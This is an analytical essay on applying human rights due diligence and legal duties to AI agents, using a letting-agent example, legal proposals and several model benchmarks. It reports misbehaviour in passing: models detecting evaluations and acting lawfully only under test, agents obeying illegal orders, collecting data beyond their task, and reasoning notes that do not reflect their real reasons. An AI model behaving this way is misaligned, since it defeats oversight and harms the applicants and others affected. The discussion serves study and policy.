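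Article 27 applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, but not choosing private tenants. The city housing office would therefore probably have to make an assessment if it used the agent to allocate public housing. The letting company would not have to, unless its agent also scored applicants' credit.

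The Working Group also criticizes the Act for setting no clear red line once a deployer has made its assessment. A deployer can find a serious risk, describe its safeguards and go ahead with deployment.

In 2024 the Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted the first binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on AI. It enters into force once five parties have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members, and it binds only those that ratify. Parties that ratify must assess and reduce the risks of AI used by public authorities or by private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's obligations or take different measures. The Working Group regards this as a gap in protection and is also concerned about the exemptions for national security and defence.

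To help with these assessments, the Council's AI committee adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024. A team first analyses the context where the system will operate, then engages the people the system may affect, assesses the risks and draws up a plan to reduce them. The team repeats the exercise as the system changes. HUDERIA rates harm by scale, scope and reversibility, much as the Guiding Principles do, but adds probability. States do not have to use it, and companies can adopt it voluntarily.

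So an ordinary letting company has no binding duty under any of the three to carry out human rights due diligence on its agent. The closest requirement is the data protection impact assessment in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the company may have to carry out because the agent profiles people. That assessment must consider risks to people's "rights and freedoms", not only to their data.

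### Agents that choose their own methods

Due diligence starts from what a company plans to do, but an agent makes its own plan. The letting company could assess "filling flats" conscientiously and still not consider that the agent might search other websites, because nobody there had proposed it.

The classification in the AI Act has the same weakness. It treats a system as high-risk based on the intended purpose its provider specifies. A general-purpose office agent can end up ranking people for something important even though its documentation never mentions that use. The Act partly deals with this by giving the heavier duties of a provider to a deployer who changes such a system's purpose to a high-risk one. But that assumes the deployer decided to change the purpose, and an agent may gradually take on high-risk tasks without such a decision.

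One response is to assess what the agent can do instead of what the company expects it to do. If the agent can open any website, the company should assume that it will, and can then remove that ability. techUK's *Agentic AI and human rights* (2026), a guest article for a British trade association, also recommends fixed points at which a person must approve the next action. Approval should be mandatory if a decision may materially affect someone's rights, livelihood or access to services.

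The article's reason is that an agent acts in steps, so errors can compound before anyone notices. If each step has an independent 2% chance of a mistake, a ten-step task will contain at least one mistake about 18% of the time.

Approval would protect the letting applicants less than one might hope. A reviewer who sees eight proposed invitations, each with a plausible reason, cannot spot a preference for familiar names, because this kind of discrimination shows up in totals. The reviewer would need running figures for each group, which would require the company to record or guess applicants' ethnic origin, itself sensitive information. The company can avoid this difficulty by submitting invented applications with the same details under different names, much as the woman in the German estate agent case did, and comparing the results.

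Agents also deal with people whom nobody listed as affected. When the letting agent searches the web for an applicant, it finds her former flatmates, her relatives and strangers who share her name. A list of affected people based on the application form would leave them out. The Guiding Principles allow a company to consult independent experts or civil society groups when it cannot reach those affected, so it could consult a tenants' association or a privacy group instead. A complaints channel open to everyone, not only customers, would let some of the others raise concerns themselves. Neither measure helps people who don't know that an agent has dealt with them, so the Working Group wants deployers to notify people before using AI systems and when those systems affect their rights.

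The developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the new model may treat names differently from the one the company tested. According to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, the UN human rights office says states cannot treat risk assessment as a one-off exercise. The Guiding Principles likewise call for a fresh assessment before major changes in an operation. But a deployer may not learn of the change, and Article 27 requires an update only when the deployer considers that something in its assessment is out of date.

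A deployer can manage this through its contract by requiring notice of updates and the right to stay on the old version while it repeats its tests. Small customers can rarely negotiate such terms, so their practical safeguard is for the developer to run the tests before each release and publish the results.

### Does due diligence become paperwork?

Critics of due diligence laws say companies can satisfy them with documents. Surya Deva, a legal scholar and former member of the UN Working Group, asked in *Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence Laws in Europe* (2023) whether the laws would be a mirage for rights-holders, because he was concerned that they regulate a company's process more than its results. Ingrid Landau had warned in 2019 of "cosmetic compliance", in which a company adopts the procedures without changing what it does.

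This could happen with the letting agent. The company could publish a policy, hold a meeting with a tenants' group, file an assessment that lists bias as a medium risk, and assign a manager to oversee the agent, while the selection ratio stays at 0.4. Even if Article 27 applied, the company might still comply with it, because it requires the deployer to describe risks and safeguards but sets no limit on the gap in selection rates.

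The Guiding Principles already address part of the objection. Their commentary says companies should not assume that due diligence "will automatically and fully absolve them from liability". The Principles also require a company to track whether its measures worked, so a file that records only good intentions is incomplete.

This requirement is easier to meet with AI agents than in most industries. An auditor checking a distant factory for forced labour depends on a visit that the owner can prepare for. A developer can run thousands of invented applications through an agent before release, changing only the names, to measure how much the names affect the outcome. The developer can repeat the test after every update and others can check the result, so a company has little excuse for never measuring this effect. An agent may behave differently when it has signs that it is being tested, so the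 developer should also compare the results with figures from actual use.

These measures help only if someone outside the company sees the number. The Working Group reported an urgent need for independent bodies to audit AI systems, and suggested that New York City's law on hiring software could be a model for AI more generally. That law requires an independent bias audit, and employers must publish a summary that includes selection ratios like the one in the letting case. But when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found that only 18 had posted audit reports. Employers have considerable discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

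## Can the law place a duty on the agent itself without making it a person?

A legislature could give an AI agent legal duties without giving it any rights. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes making AI agents "legal actors", which means the law would treat their acts as their own and impose duties on them. A court could then decide whether an agent had broken a duty, as it does with a person.

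Their main concern is "AI henchmen", agents that obey a principal's orders whether or not they are legal. They want the law to require agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in government and other high-stakes work. But telling an agent to follow the law achieves little if no law applies to it. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares this to telling cows or rocks to do so. Legal actor status would give agents legal duties, mostly from existing constitutional and criminal law. Human rights duties would therefore reach agents mainly through national law rather than treaties.

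### Duties without rights

The law already gives rights to young children, people in comas and some rivers while imposing few or no duties on them, because they cannot reason about other people's rights and adjust what they do. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law can also impose duties without granting rights. On their account, it can oblige an entity to comply if the entity's behaviour responds to legal reasoning, whether or not it has interests worth protecting.

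Hohfeld's scheme supports them. If the letting agent had a duty not to rank applicants by surname, the applicants would have the matching claim, and the agent would gain no right. It would need only a privilege to disobey orders that conflicted with its duty. Human agents already have this privilege, since they have no duty to obey unlawful instructions from their principals.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that enslaved people had legal duties but no rights, and they reject slave codes as a model for anything. They suppose that no group has had duties without rights since abolition because the only natural beings that respond to legal reasoning are humans, who should all have rights. They also doubt that a society could withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely once the agents became important to its economy.

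Some legal scholars want to revive Roman slave law for AI because it dealt with persons who were also things, according to the philosopher David Gunkel, interviewed in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR. Gunkel is uncomfortable with this. Slavery was monstrous because enslaved people had interests that the law ignored, so the comparison counts against legal actor status only if agents have interests too. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether they do.

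It is also debatable whether a legal actor would be a non-person. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on a dictionary definition under which legal persons have both rights and duties. But Liebman (2026) says in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the dominant theory counts anything with legal rights *or* duties as a person. On that theory, an agent with a single duty would be a person of a minimal kind. Calling the agent a person would not change what it had to do, but it could matter in places that forbid AI personhood.

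### Actual and fictive duties

O'Keefe distinguishes actual duties from fictive ones. An agent with an actual duty can break the law in the same sense as a person can. Saying that an agent breached a fictive duty only means that it did something that would have been illegal if a human had done it.

Officials already make this comparison. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, over how a man had allegedly used the chatbot to plan a mass shooting. Kaste quotes him saying that "if it was a person on the other end of that screen", prosecutors would be bringing a murder charge.

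O'Keefe accepts that the fictive approach has advantages. It needs no new legal category and fits the way people talk. Lawyers also reason like this about immunity, since they can call a king's act unlawful even if no court can try him. But he prefers actual duties, for these reasons:

- Agents may soon do things that no human could, such as copying themselves, dealing with hundreds of people at once or erasing their own memory. A court would struggle to imagine a human doing the same.
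- Lawmakers may want rules that apply only to AI agents. No human could break such a rule, so there would be nothing to compare.
- Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work. Extending this rule to AI agents requires the agent to have committed a wrong, and so to have had a duty.
- If lawmakers later wanted to give agents rights, they could add them more easily to a status that already existed.

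Employers' liability is a weaker argument for giving AI agents actual duties than it seems, because the law can also hold people liable by treating an agent as if it had duties. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, takes this approach with developers. It would make some of them strictly liable for certain injuries if their model did something that would be a crime or a civil wrong if an adult human did it. O'Keefe concedes that courts could use the same fiction to hold employers liable, though he thinks actual duties would be simpler.

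In the letting case, the fictive test is easy to apply to the ranking, as long as the court specifies which human it is comparing the software with. A German estate agent who ranked applicants as the software did would have broken the law. A junior employee might not be personally liable everywhere, and the comparison would then lead back to the company's liability.

The data collection is harder to judge. A court can assess the conduct of a person who looks up one applicant. But in the earlier example, 200 landlords use the agent on 400,000 applications, and one person spending ten minutes on each would need about 37 working years. The court would have to decide whether many small intrusions add up to a serious one, and comparing the agent to a human clerk does not help much with that.

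If the agent had an actual duty, the court could simply ask whether it had collected more than its task required. A rejected applicant could then obtain a ruling that the agent had wronged her. Any compensation would still have to come from the company, which already owes her much the same duty. If she can sue a solvent company, it makes little difference to her whether the agent's duty is actual or fictive.

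### Hammers and knives

Critics object that an AI agent is only a tool. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Oklahoma legislator Cody Maynard as saying AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". Maynard was talking about rights, but his point also applies to duties, because people do not sue tools.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that we blame the stabber and not the knife, but that if a knife could perceive an imminent murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to. Unlike ordinary tools, an AI agent can reason about a law and change its behaviour accordingly.

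This shows that agents differ from hammers, but not that the duty should fall on the agent. If such knives existed, a legislature would probably order manufacturers to fit the mechanism. O'Keefe and colleagues also want duties on developers. The agent's own duties would then set the standard for its design, so lawmakers would not need to list every forbidden behaviour. A fictive duty could set that standard almost as well.

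### Intent

Most crimes and many civil wrongs require a mental state such as intent or knowledge. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law can treat many of these states as functional. An intention, for example, consists largely of a disposition to pursue some end and avoid what would frustrate it. Courts cannot see into human minds either, so they infer intent from outward evidence. For an AI agent, the evidence could include:

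- its instructions and the information it received
- the way its developer trained it
- the reasoning it wrote out while working
- findings from interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally.

If none of this were good enough, lawmakers could remove the mental element and prohibit the act alone. For example, they could forbid an agent from making false statements to obtain property when a reasonable person with the same information would have expected harm.

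If the letting agent's working notes included a remark that foreign tenants tend to leave early, that would be good evidence of a discriminatory purpose. Notes that mentioned only income and references would be much weaker evidence of an innocent one, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer. O'Keefe and colleagues warn against inferring innocence from innocent-looking notes. Such evidence would matter most in an American equal protection claim, where the applicants would have to prove purpose.

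### Moral agency

A deeper objection is that software cannot be responsible for anything. The political theorist Toni Erskine holds that current AI systems are not moral agents and so cannot bear duties or blame. In her account, a moral agent can deliberate, understand its actions and their likely results, evaluate its reasons and act on that reflection. States and other organisations can qualify as well as people, and machines might one day. The threshold is fairly modest, since people meet it despite limited knowledge and erratic reasoning. But she regards today's systems as the tools of whoever uses them, and she warns that treating them as responsible misplaces the blame.

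O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the law's aim here is to protect life, liberty and the rule of law, whatever the truth about machine minds. This reply works for much of the law, which often imposes liability without moral fault. Lawrence Solum, an American legal scholar who wrote about AI personhood in the early 1990s, told Kaste that the law could make AI systems "limited-purpose legal persons" tomorrow, able to sue and own shares. But he opposes criminal liability for today's models because they lack the capacities of a moral being.

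Human rights duties are closer to criminal law in this respect. Telling an applicant that an agent violated her human rights implies that someone wronged her, not merely that a system malfunctioned. If nothing in the software can appreciate the wrong, that implication is misleading. Erskine's view is therefore a stronger objection to accusing an agent of human rights violations than to requiring it to comply with a discrimination statute.

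### Who benefits from blaming the agent?

Thaddeus Claggett, an Ohio legislator who sponsored a bill against AI personhood, told Kaste that he wants to stop people and companies from shifting their culpability to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a duty on the agent does not replace the duties of its developer and user. In their view, the developer and user have created and directed a new kind of actor and should make sure that it follows the law. They also argue that if agents had no legal duties, a company could replace an employee who owed such duties with software that owed none.

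The outcome depends on the liability rule that accompanies the duty. A finding against the agent helps the applicant if the company is liable whenever its agent breaks a duty, but it helps the company if the company can escape liability by proving that the agent exceeded its instructions. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told Kaste that courts might need to distinguish an AI's actions from its user's, as they do when employees break company rules and commit crimes. The letting company could use that distinction in its defence, because it never mentioned names.

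A legislature could prevent this by specifying that an agent's duty never reduces anyone else's. Banning duties on agents would not prevent it by itself. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the state bills, points out that a ban on AI liability does not make companies more accountable, and that the law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm.

### Can a duty work without a sanction?

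An AI agent usually owns nothing and cannot go to prison, so it is hard to punish. O'Keefe and colleagues respond that good design can make sanctions less necessary. They borrow from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who observed that a speed bump slows drivers without a fine. The law already shapes the design of companies in a similar way. It permits them to form only for lawful purposes, allows courts to dissolve persistent offenders, and makes directors liable if they deliberately cause the company to break the law.

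They also contrast two attitudes to law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares only about the penalties he might suffer. The British philosopher H.L.A. Hart described people who accept a rule as a guide to their own conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers can build agents that act like the people Hart described, regardless of what the agents experience, if anything.

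In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) considers the legal part of this plan feasible but doubts the engineering. No current method can guarantee that a capable agent will keep following the law after deployment. The worry is "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully during evaluations but differently once oversight weakens. In experiments, some models have detected that they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour to pass.

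Hernandez Delgado also points out that following the letter of the law can defeat its purpose. An AI letting agent that must ignore surnames might sort applicants by where they went to school, with much the same result. To avoid this, it would have to infer the rule's purpose, which requires moral and social judgment. Needing that judgment removes much of the advantage law was supposed to have over human values as an easier target for training.

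Lawmakers could still subject an agent to sanctions without making it a person. Hernandez Delgado's best examples are Spanish entities without legal personality, such as investment funds and communities of flat owners, and British authorised unit trusts. They have their own tax status and separate assets, and claimants can sue them. An AI agent could similarly have a tax number, a human representative and a fund to pay fines and damages. A regulator could approve the agent in advance and withdraw its access to computing power if it kept breaking the law.

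These examples show that courts can deal with non-persons, but the entities hold property, so they have rights as well as duties. People also have a stake in that property, so they have reason to care about a fine. If the letting company had to pay into the agent's fund, a fine would in effect fall on the company. The fund would then work much like compulsory insurance and would help applicants if the company went bankrupt.

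Sanctions also require a court to identify the offender. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that AI systems can copy, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often several instances running on more than one model. If a regulator shut down the copy that ranked one landlord's applicants, the copies working for the other 199 landlords would keep running.

### The AI warden

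O'Keefe and colleagues' best example involves government immunity. They imagine an American prisoner who must take medicine every day to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden retaliates by forging a doctor's note to get the pharmacy to stop the medicine. The state has sovereign immunity, so the prisoner cannot sue it for damages. He can sue the warden under Section 1983, and the state will probably pay, because states commonly cover such awards against their officials.

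If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner has no claim against it, because it is not a "person" under Section 1983, so the state has no award to cover. The pharmacy staff are not liable either, because they believed the note. The prisoner therefore has nobody to sue for the same injury.

The example is slightly oversimplified, since a court might hold an official liable for knowingly putting an unsafe system in charge, and the state would remain responsible under international law. But victims of American officials often depend on a claim against an individual, and replacing the individual with software can remove that claim. It also removes a deterrent, because officials may refuse an illegal order for fear of prosecution, and a would-be dictator needs many officials to comply. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that this protection would be lost if governments were staffed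 by AI henchmen.

Placing a duty on the AI warden would not get the prisoner compensated, though, unless Congress also changed Section 1983 and somebody agreed to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues would instead keep agents out of jobs like the warden's unless they have been shown to follow the law. Lawmakers could also let prisoners sue the state for what its software does. The example is therefore a good argument for agents that refuse unlawful acts, but a weaker argument for saying they owe the prisoner anything.

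### What is different about human rights duties

Many human rights duties are less specific than a ban on fraud. Article 17 of the Covenant, for example, prohibits "arbitrary" interference with privacy without listing which searches are arbitrary. Such vague wording no longer rules out a duty, because current models can reason about it in ordinary language. Legal scholars used to assume that programmers would have to translate every law into code, which would have made words like "arbitrary" nearly useless to a machine.

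Proportionality is a bigger problem. Many rights allow an interference that serves a legitimate aim, goes no further than necessary and does not burden the person more than the aim justifies. The letting agent could work out that asking applicants for a payslip is less intrusive than searching the web. But it would also have to decide whether the company's interest in reliable tenants justifies a particular search, and judges disagree on questions like this, as the eleven-to-six vote in *Bărbulescu* shows. If one agent made this judgment for thousands of landlords, its developer's training choices would largely determine how much privacy tenants had.

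This weakens one of the main arguments for law-following agents, that law has more democratic legitimacy than the values developers choose. The argument is persuasive for a definite statute, but less so for a balancing test that an agent applies before any court has considered the matter. Agents could refuse in clear cases and refer doubtful ones to a person, much as O'Keefe and colleagues expect them to consult lawyers about hard questions.

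Whether an agent can follow a duty depends on the duty's content as well as its wording. An agent can follow a duty to refrain because it only has to avoid doing something, such as sorting applicants by surname or opening their old forum posts. Even then it may need help, because a copy of the agent that handles only a few applications would need someone else to supply figures from a larger set before it could detect bias in its own ranking.

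An agent could not fulfil a duty to provide housing, because it has no flats or money. If it promised an applicant a flat against the company's wishes, it would be giving away the company's property. The tribunal in *Urbaser* declined to place a similar duty to provide on a company, which, unlike the agent, had assets of its own.

Remedies raise the same difficulty. If the company allowed it, the agent might be able to delete an applicant's data, run the ranking again or write to those it had rejected. It could not pay compensation or reserve a flat for someone. A duty to remedy would in effect order the agent to spend someone else's money, so it would be better to place that duty on the owner of the money.

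### Laws about AI personhood

In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they caused. The proposal was about compensation, not human rights. More than 150 experts opposed it in a 2018 open letter, arguing among other things that a robot, unlike a company, has no human beings behind it to direct it. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

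Several US state legislatures have tried to rule out AI personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted four states with such laws by 1 September and bills in eight more. The laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems already had no legal rights or duties in those states. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood.

AI Frontiers describes all four laws as bans. Liebman reads North Dakota's differently, noting that legislators removed the prohibition before they passed it and left only a general definition of "person". The wording matters because some of these laws would permit a status with duties alone:

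| State | What the law or bill provides | Could the state still place duties on AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Unclear, since it depends on whether duties alone amount to personhood |
| North Dakota, 2023 | Defines "person" for the state's code | Yes, by a law that names AI agents |
| Utah, 2024 | No court or legislature may grant AI "legal personhood" | Arguably, since the definition refers to "rights and obligations" together |
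| Tennessee, 2026 | "Person" in the state's code does not include AI | Yes, by a law that names AI agents |
| Missouri, bill | AI cannot bear fault or liability in its own right | No |

The Utah definition comes from the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024). The legislative tracker FastDemocracy records that Tennessee's change became law in April 2026. The Missouri wording, taken from a summary by the Missouri House of Representatives, goes furthest because it excludes liability itself, whatever the agent's status.

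A later legislature could repeal even Utah's law. But The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises the laws and bills for having no expiry date or procedure for reviewing the science. It reported in June that Oklahoma's House had passed its bill by 94 votes to 2, and that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, was challenging Utah's law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers.

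### Should agents have rights too?

Some scholars would go in the opposite direction. Su and Teo (2026), in *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, develop four arguments for rights that do not depend on an agent being conscious or a moral person:

- Agency law already gives human agents a legal position, and parts of it might extend to AI agents.
- Agents are becoming so embedded in social life that the law needs a way to fit their actions into its rules on responsibility.
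- Agents may have abilities that justify rights, such as helping large numbers of people to coordinate.
- Rights for agents could limit the power of the companies that control them.

In *Does AI Have Rights?*, Sunstein (2026) ties moral rights to the capacity for emotions such as joy and distress, so an AI system without emotions has no moral rights. He accepts that lawmakers might still grant it legal rights because they are useful. He therefore disagrees with Su and Teo mostly about what agents deserve, and less about what a legislature may do.

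Rights could make duties easier to enforce. AI Frontiers cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that advanced agents should be able to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them accountable. An agent with its own money would have something to lose. But it could use that money to gain power, and a company could make any number of copies of an agent to hold rights on the company's behalf. AI Frontiers acknowledges both dangers and says that nobody yet knows whether legal incentives would influence an agent's behaviour.

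Su and Teo also consider the objection that duties alone would be enough. The objection is strong against their argument from social life, which supports duties just as much as rights. It is weaker against their argument about corporate power, because an agent's duty to refuse illegal orders won't protect anyone for long if its owner can retrain it until it obeys. The law could give the agent a right to remain unaltered, or it could forbid the owner to retrain it to obey illegal orders, which would again be a duty on a person.

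## Do AI agents behave as human rights norms require?

A legal duty on an AI agent would be useful only if the agent could recognise when the duty applied and act on it. Even if the duty stays with the letting company, the company needs to know how its agent will behave. Researchers have tested AI models on human rights in several ways since 2025, and the tests measure different things:

- Stated opinion: whether the model approves when a government limits a right.
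- Legal analysis: whether it can pick out the obligation, the rule and the remedy in a set of facts.
- Choice: which side it takes in a dilemma.
- Advice: whether its suggestions would work for someone who cannot use their rights in practice.
- Conduct: what it does with software tools while working on a task.

Only tests of conduct give direct evidence about agents. The other tests show whether a model has the knowledge and judgment an agent would need.

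### Opinions about limiting rights

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) measured how readily models accept limits on the rights in the Universal Declaration. They used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, covering 24 articles at two levels of severity, in normal times, civil unrest and natural disasters. Translating the scenarios into seven other languages brought the total to 1,152. Between June and October 2025, the researchers queried eleven models, which responded in a paragraph. GPT-4.1 then scored each response from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it).

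The models endorsed limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. A natural disaster raised their endorsement scores more than civil unrest did. Most models also endorsed limits more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, had an average score of 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi for the same scenarios.

Instructions had a larger effect. The researchers told each model to defend either individual rights or government authority, and in English, scores under the two instructions differed by an average of 3.1 points on a scale four points wide. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had one of the lowest scores without instructions (2.27), rose to almost 5 when told to defend the government. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4. Deployers write instructions like these for their agents, so a model's default opinions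 may not hold once it is deployed.

A high score can be correct, because human rights law permits many restrictions. One scenario, classed as a minor limit on freedom from slavery, describes three months of compulsory community service with a stipend. The Covenant exempts "normal civil obligations" from its ban on forced labour, so a government could at least defend the scheme. The human benchmark is also weak. Four computer science students rated 20 of the scenarios, and any two of them gave the same score only 21% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence that models' answers are unstable than that they are wrong.

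In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) asked five older models to complete an international survey of values. The models whose answers were less typical of rich Western countries were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. Some agreed, for example, that a husband should always know where his wife is.

### Analysing a human rights case

HumRightsBench tests language models on the steps that a human rights lawyer takes. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot of it in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, with nine scenarios, all on the right to water. In one, residents of a poor settlement walk for hours to contaminated sources while the state spends its budget on industrial projects. The model has to identify the obligation the state most clearly violated and the kind of failure, choose the applicable rule, rank several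 rules by relevance, and propose up to ten remedies. The researchers tested four models in May 2026 and ran each question five times.

| Model | Obligation | Kind of failure | Applicable rule | Ranking rules | Remedies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54.0% | 71.0% | 76.5% | 24.0% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 67.5% | 71.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 59.5% | 77.4% | 18.0% | 52.0% | 50.8% |
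| Qwen 3.5-9B | 39.4% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 2.5% | 53.1% | 33.9% |

The three large models were much better at finding the correct treaty article than at recognising whether the state had failed to respect, protect or fulfil the right. This weakness is serious because a lawyer who mistakes the obligation will probably propose the wrong remedy.

The low ranking scores partly reflect a strict pass mark. The researchers compared the model's order with the correct one using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A pass required at least 0.7. Five rules make ten pairs, so a model could reverse only one pair and still pass, since one reversal gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 and two give 0.6.

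The remedy scores are even less informative. A program compared the wording of each answer with a reference list, using a pass mark that the researchers had set with the help of two human raters. The raters agreed on what should pass barely more often than chance would predict. Human rights experts also doubted some of the questions on obligations and failures, so a few of the answers marked wrong there may be defensible.

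All the questions are about what a state should have done, so even answering every one correctly would not show what a model would do with an applicant's personal data.

### Choosing between a right and a result

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions that required them to take a side. Two of the researchers wrote 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration and put them to four models between November 2025 and February 2026. The same two researchers then labelled the 4,496 answers by hand. When they checked a sample of 270 of each other's labels, they agreed on 82%.

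Evaluators judged 42.1% of answers from xAI's Grok 4.1 to be misaligned with the Declaration, along with 35.8% from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.2% from ChatGPT 5.1 and 10.2% from Fanar 2, a Qatari model. Fanar's low figure makes it look better than it should, because another 12.5% of its responses were refusals or evasions, or were blocked by a filter.

The models seldom rejected a right openly, but they tended to argue for the same result on grounds of efficiency, science or risk. Asked whether police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily because of crime statistics, three of the four said yes, and none of those three considered that heavier patrols lead to more arrests, which then seem to confirm the statistics. An AI letting agent could go wrong in the same way by ranking applicants on how long similar tenants had stayed, without ever having to mention anyone's origin.

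Some of the labels are debatable. Grok and Gemini both supported detaining a man who had publicly made credible death threats but had not yet hurt anyone. Raad and colleagues labelled this misaligned because Article 9 of the Declaration forbids arbitrary detention. But the European Convention on Human Rights allows detention where it is reasonably necessary to prevent an offence, and in many countries a death threat is a crime. The researchers also designed the questions as a stress test, so Grok's 42% does not estimate how often it would go wrong in ordinary use.

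### Advice that a person can use

A model can understand someone's situation without helping them. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 requests for help from fictional people who cannot exercise rights they formally hold. One is a doctoral student in the United States who cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. These fictional people leave such obstacles unstated, as real people usually do, so the model has to infer them. A judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the responses of 15 models from 1 to 5.

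Every model scored higher for understanding the situation than for giving advice the person could act on, by 0.81 points on average. A typical failure would be to suggest that the student apply for an emergency visa, which the ban rules out. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had only a small gap, scoring 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for usable advice. But it averaged only 3.08 for the safety of its advice, and no other model scored higher. An agent could do more harm than an adviser because it might submit the visa application in the student's name.

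### A human rights taxonomy as feedback

Developers could try to improve these results by using human rights in training. In one common method, a model produces an answer, a second model scores it against written rules, and training adjusts the first model towards answers that score well. Those rules could include human rights norms.

Three Google researchers, Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran (2026), tested the scoring step in *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* They had two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, assess 100 simulated failures by AI agents under two taxonomies, or lists of possible harms. One came from the Universal Declaration and core human rights principles. The other, AIR 2024, combines safety rules from eight government policies and 16 corporate guidelines.

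In their main example, a user asks an agent whether anyone has already invented a new self-locking surgical suture. The agent misses a description in a Japanese manual and wrongly concludes that the user can patent the design. Both taxonomies caught the mistake, but the feedback differed:

- Under AIR 2024, the problem was advice in a heavily regulated industry. The agent should call its findings preliminary, add a disclaimer and recommend a patent attorney.
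- Under the human rights taxonomy, the problem was that a restrictive patent could keep an affordable medical device from patients. The agent should suggest consulting clinical and legal experts, and consider licences that protect access in poor countries.

The second response takes account of people who never used the agent. This would matter in the letting case, where a disclaimer would protect the company but not the applicants. In the human rights version, the judging models were also told to consider how vulnerable the affected people were and whether the harm could be undone.

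The experiment shows that changing the taxonomy can change the feedback, but the researchers did not train an agent on that feedback, so they did not show that it would make an agent behave better. The human rights feedback is also not clearly more useful in the example. Searching Japanese sources would have prevented the error, but as the researchers describe the feedback, neither version includes that instruction. A user who wanted a patent search also might not welcome advice on humanitarian licensing.

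The choice of judge model could affect the results as much as the taxonomy does. When Raad and colleagues gave four models the same instructions for judging borderline answers, one classed 62% of the answers as misaligned and another classed 9%.

### What developers tell their models

Some developers already publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes privacy, equal treatment and the rule of law among the values Claude should weigh. It also tells Claude to refuse to help a business act illegally against its users, for example by discriminating against them or collecting their data without authorisation. The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* describe human rights as paramount to the company's mission and tell models not to take illegal actions.

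Anthropic's specific rule on discrimination protects users, meaning people who interact with the model. It would not clearly cover the letting applicants, who only filled in a form that the agent later ranked. They would have to rely on the more general values, which Claude weighs against others. OpenAI's rule against illegal actions is not limited to users, but it protects the applicants only if the model identifies the ranking as illegal.

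Google's AI Principles cover the company's decisions about what to build, but not how a Gemini agent should choose tenants. In a February 2025 post quoted by Common Dreams (2025), Google promised that its choice of research and applications would stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google (2026) wrote in an update on responsible AI that the principles still guide its work.

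### What agents do at work

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the test of conduct closest to the letting case. It gives models innocent office requests that they can carry out lawfully or unlawfully, in six areas including data protection and discrimination. The researchers wrote 60 requests and expanded them to 600. A program checked what each model entered into its software tools against a list of unlawful entries based on EU legislation.

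None of the seven models did well. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted lawfully in 55.3% of trials, and Qwen3 14B, the lowest-scoring model, did so in 38.1%. Giving Gemini the text of the relevant law made a negligible difference. But these are 2025 models, and the expanded requests were uneven. In the worst area, the models used the necessary tool in only about 30% of trials, and the researchers had to discard the rest.

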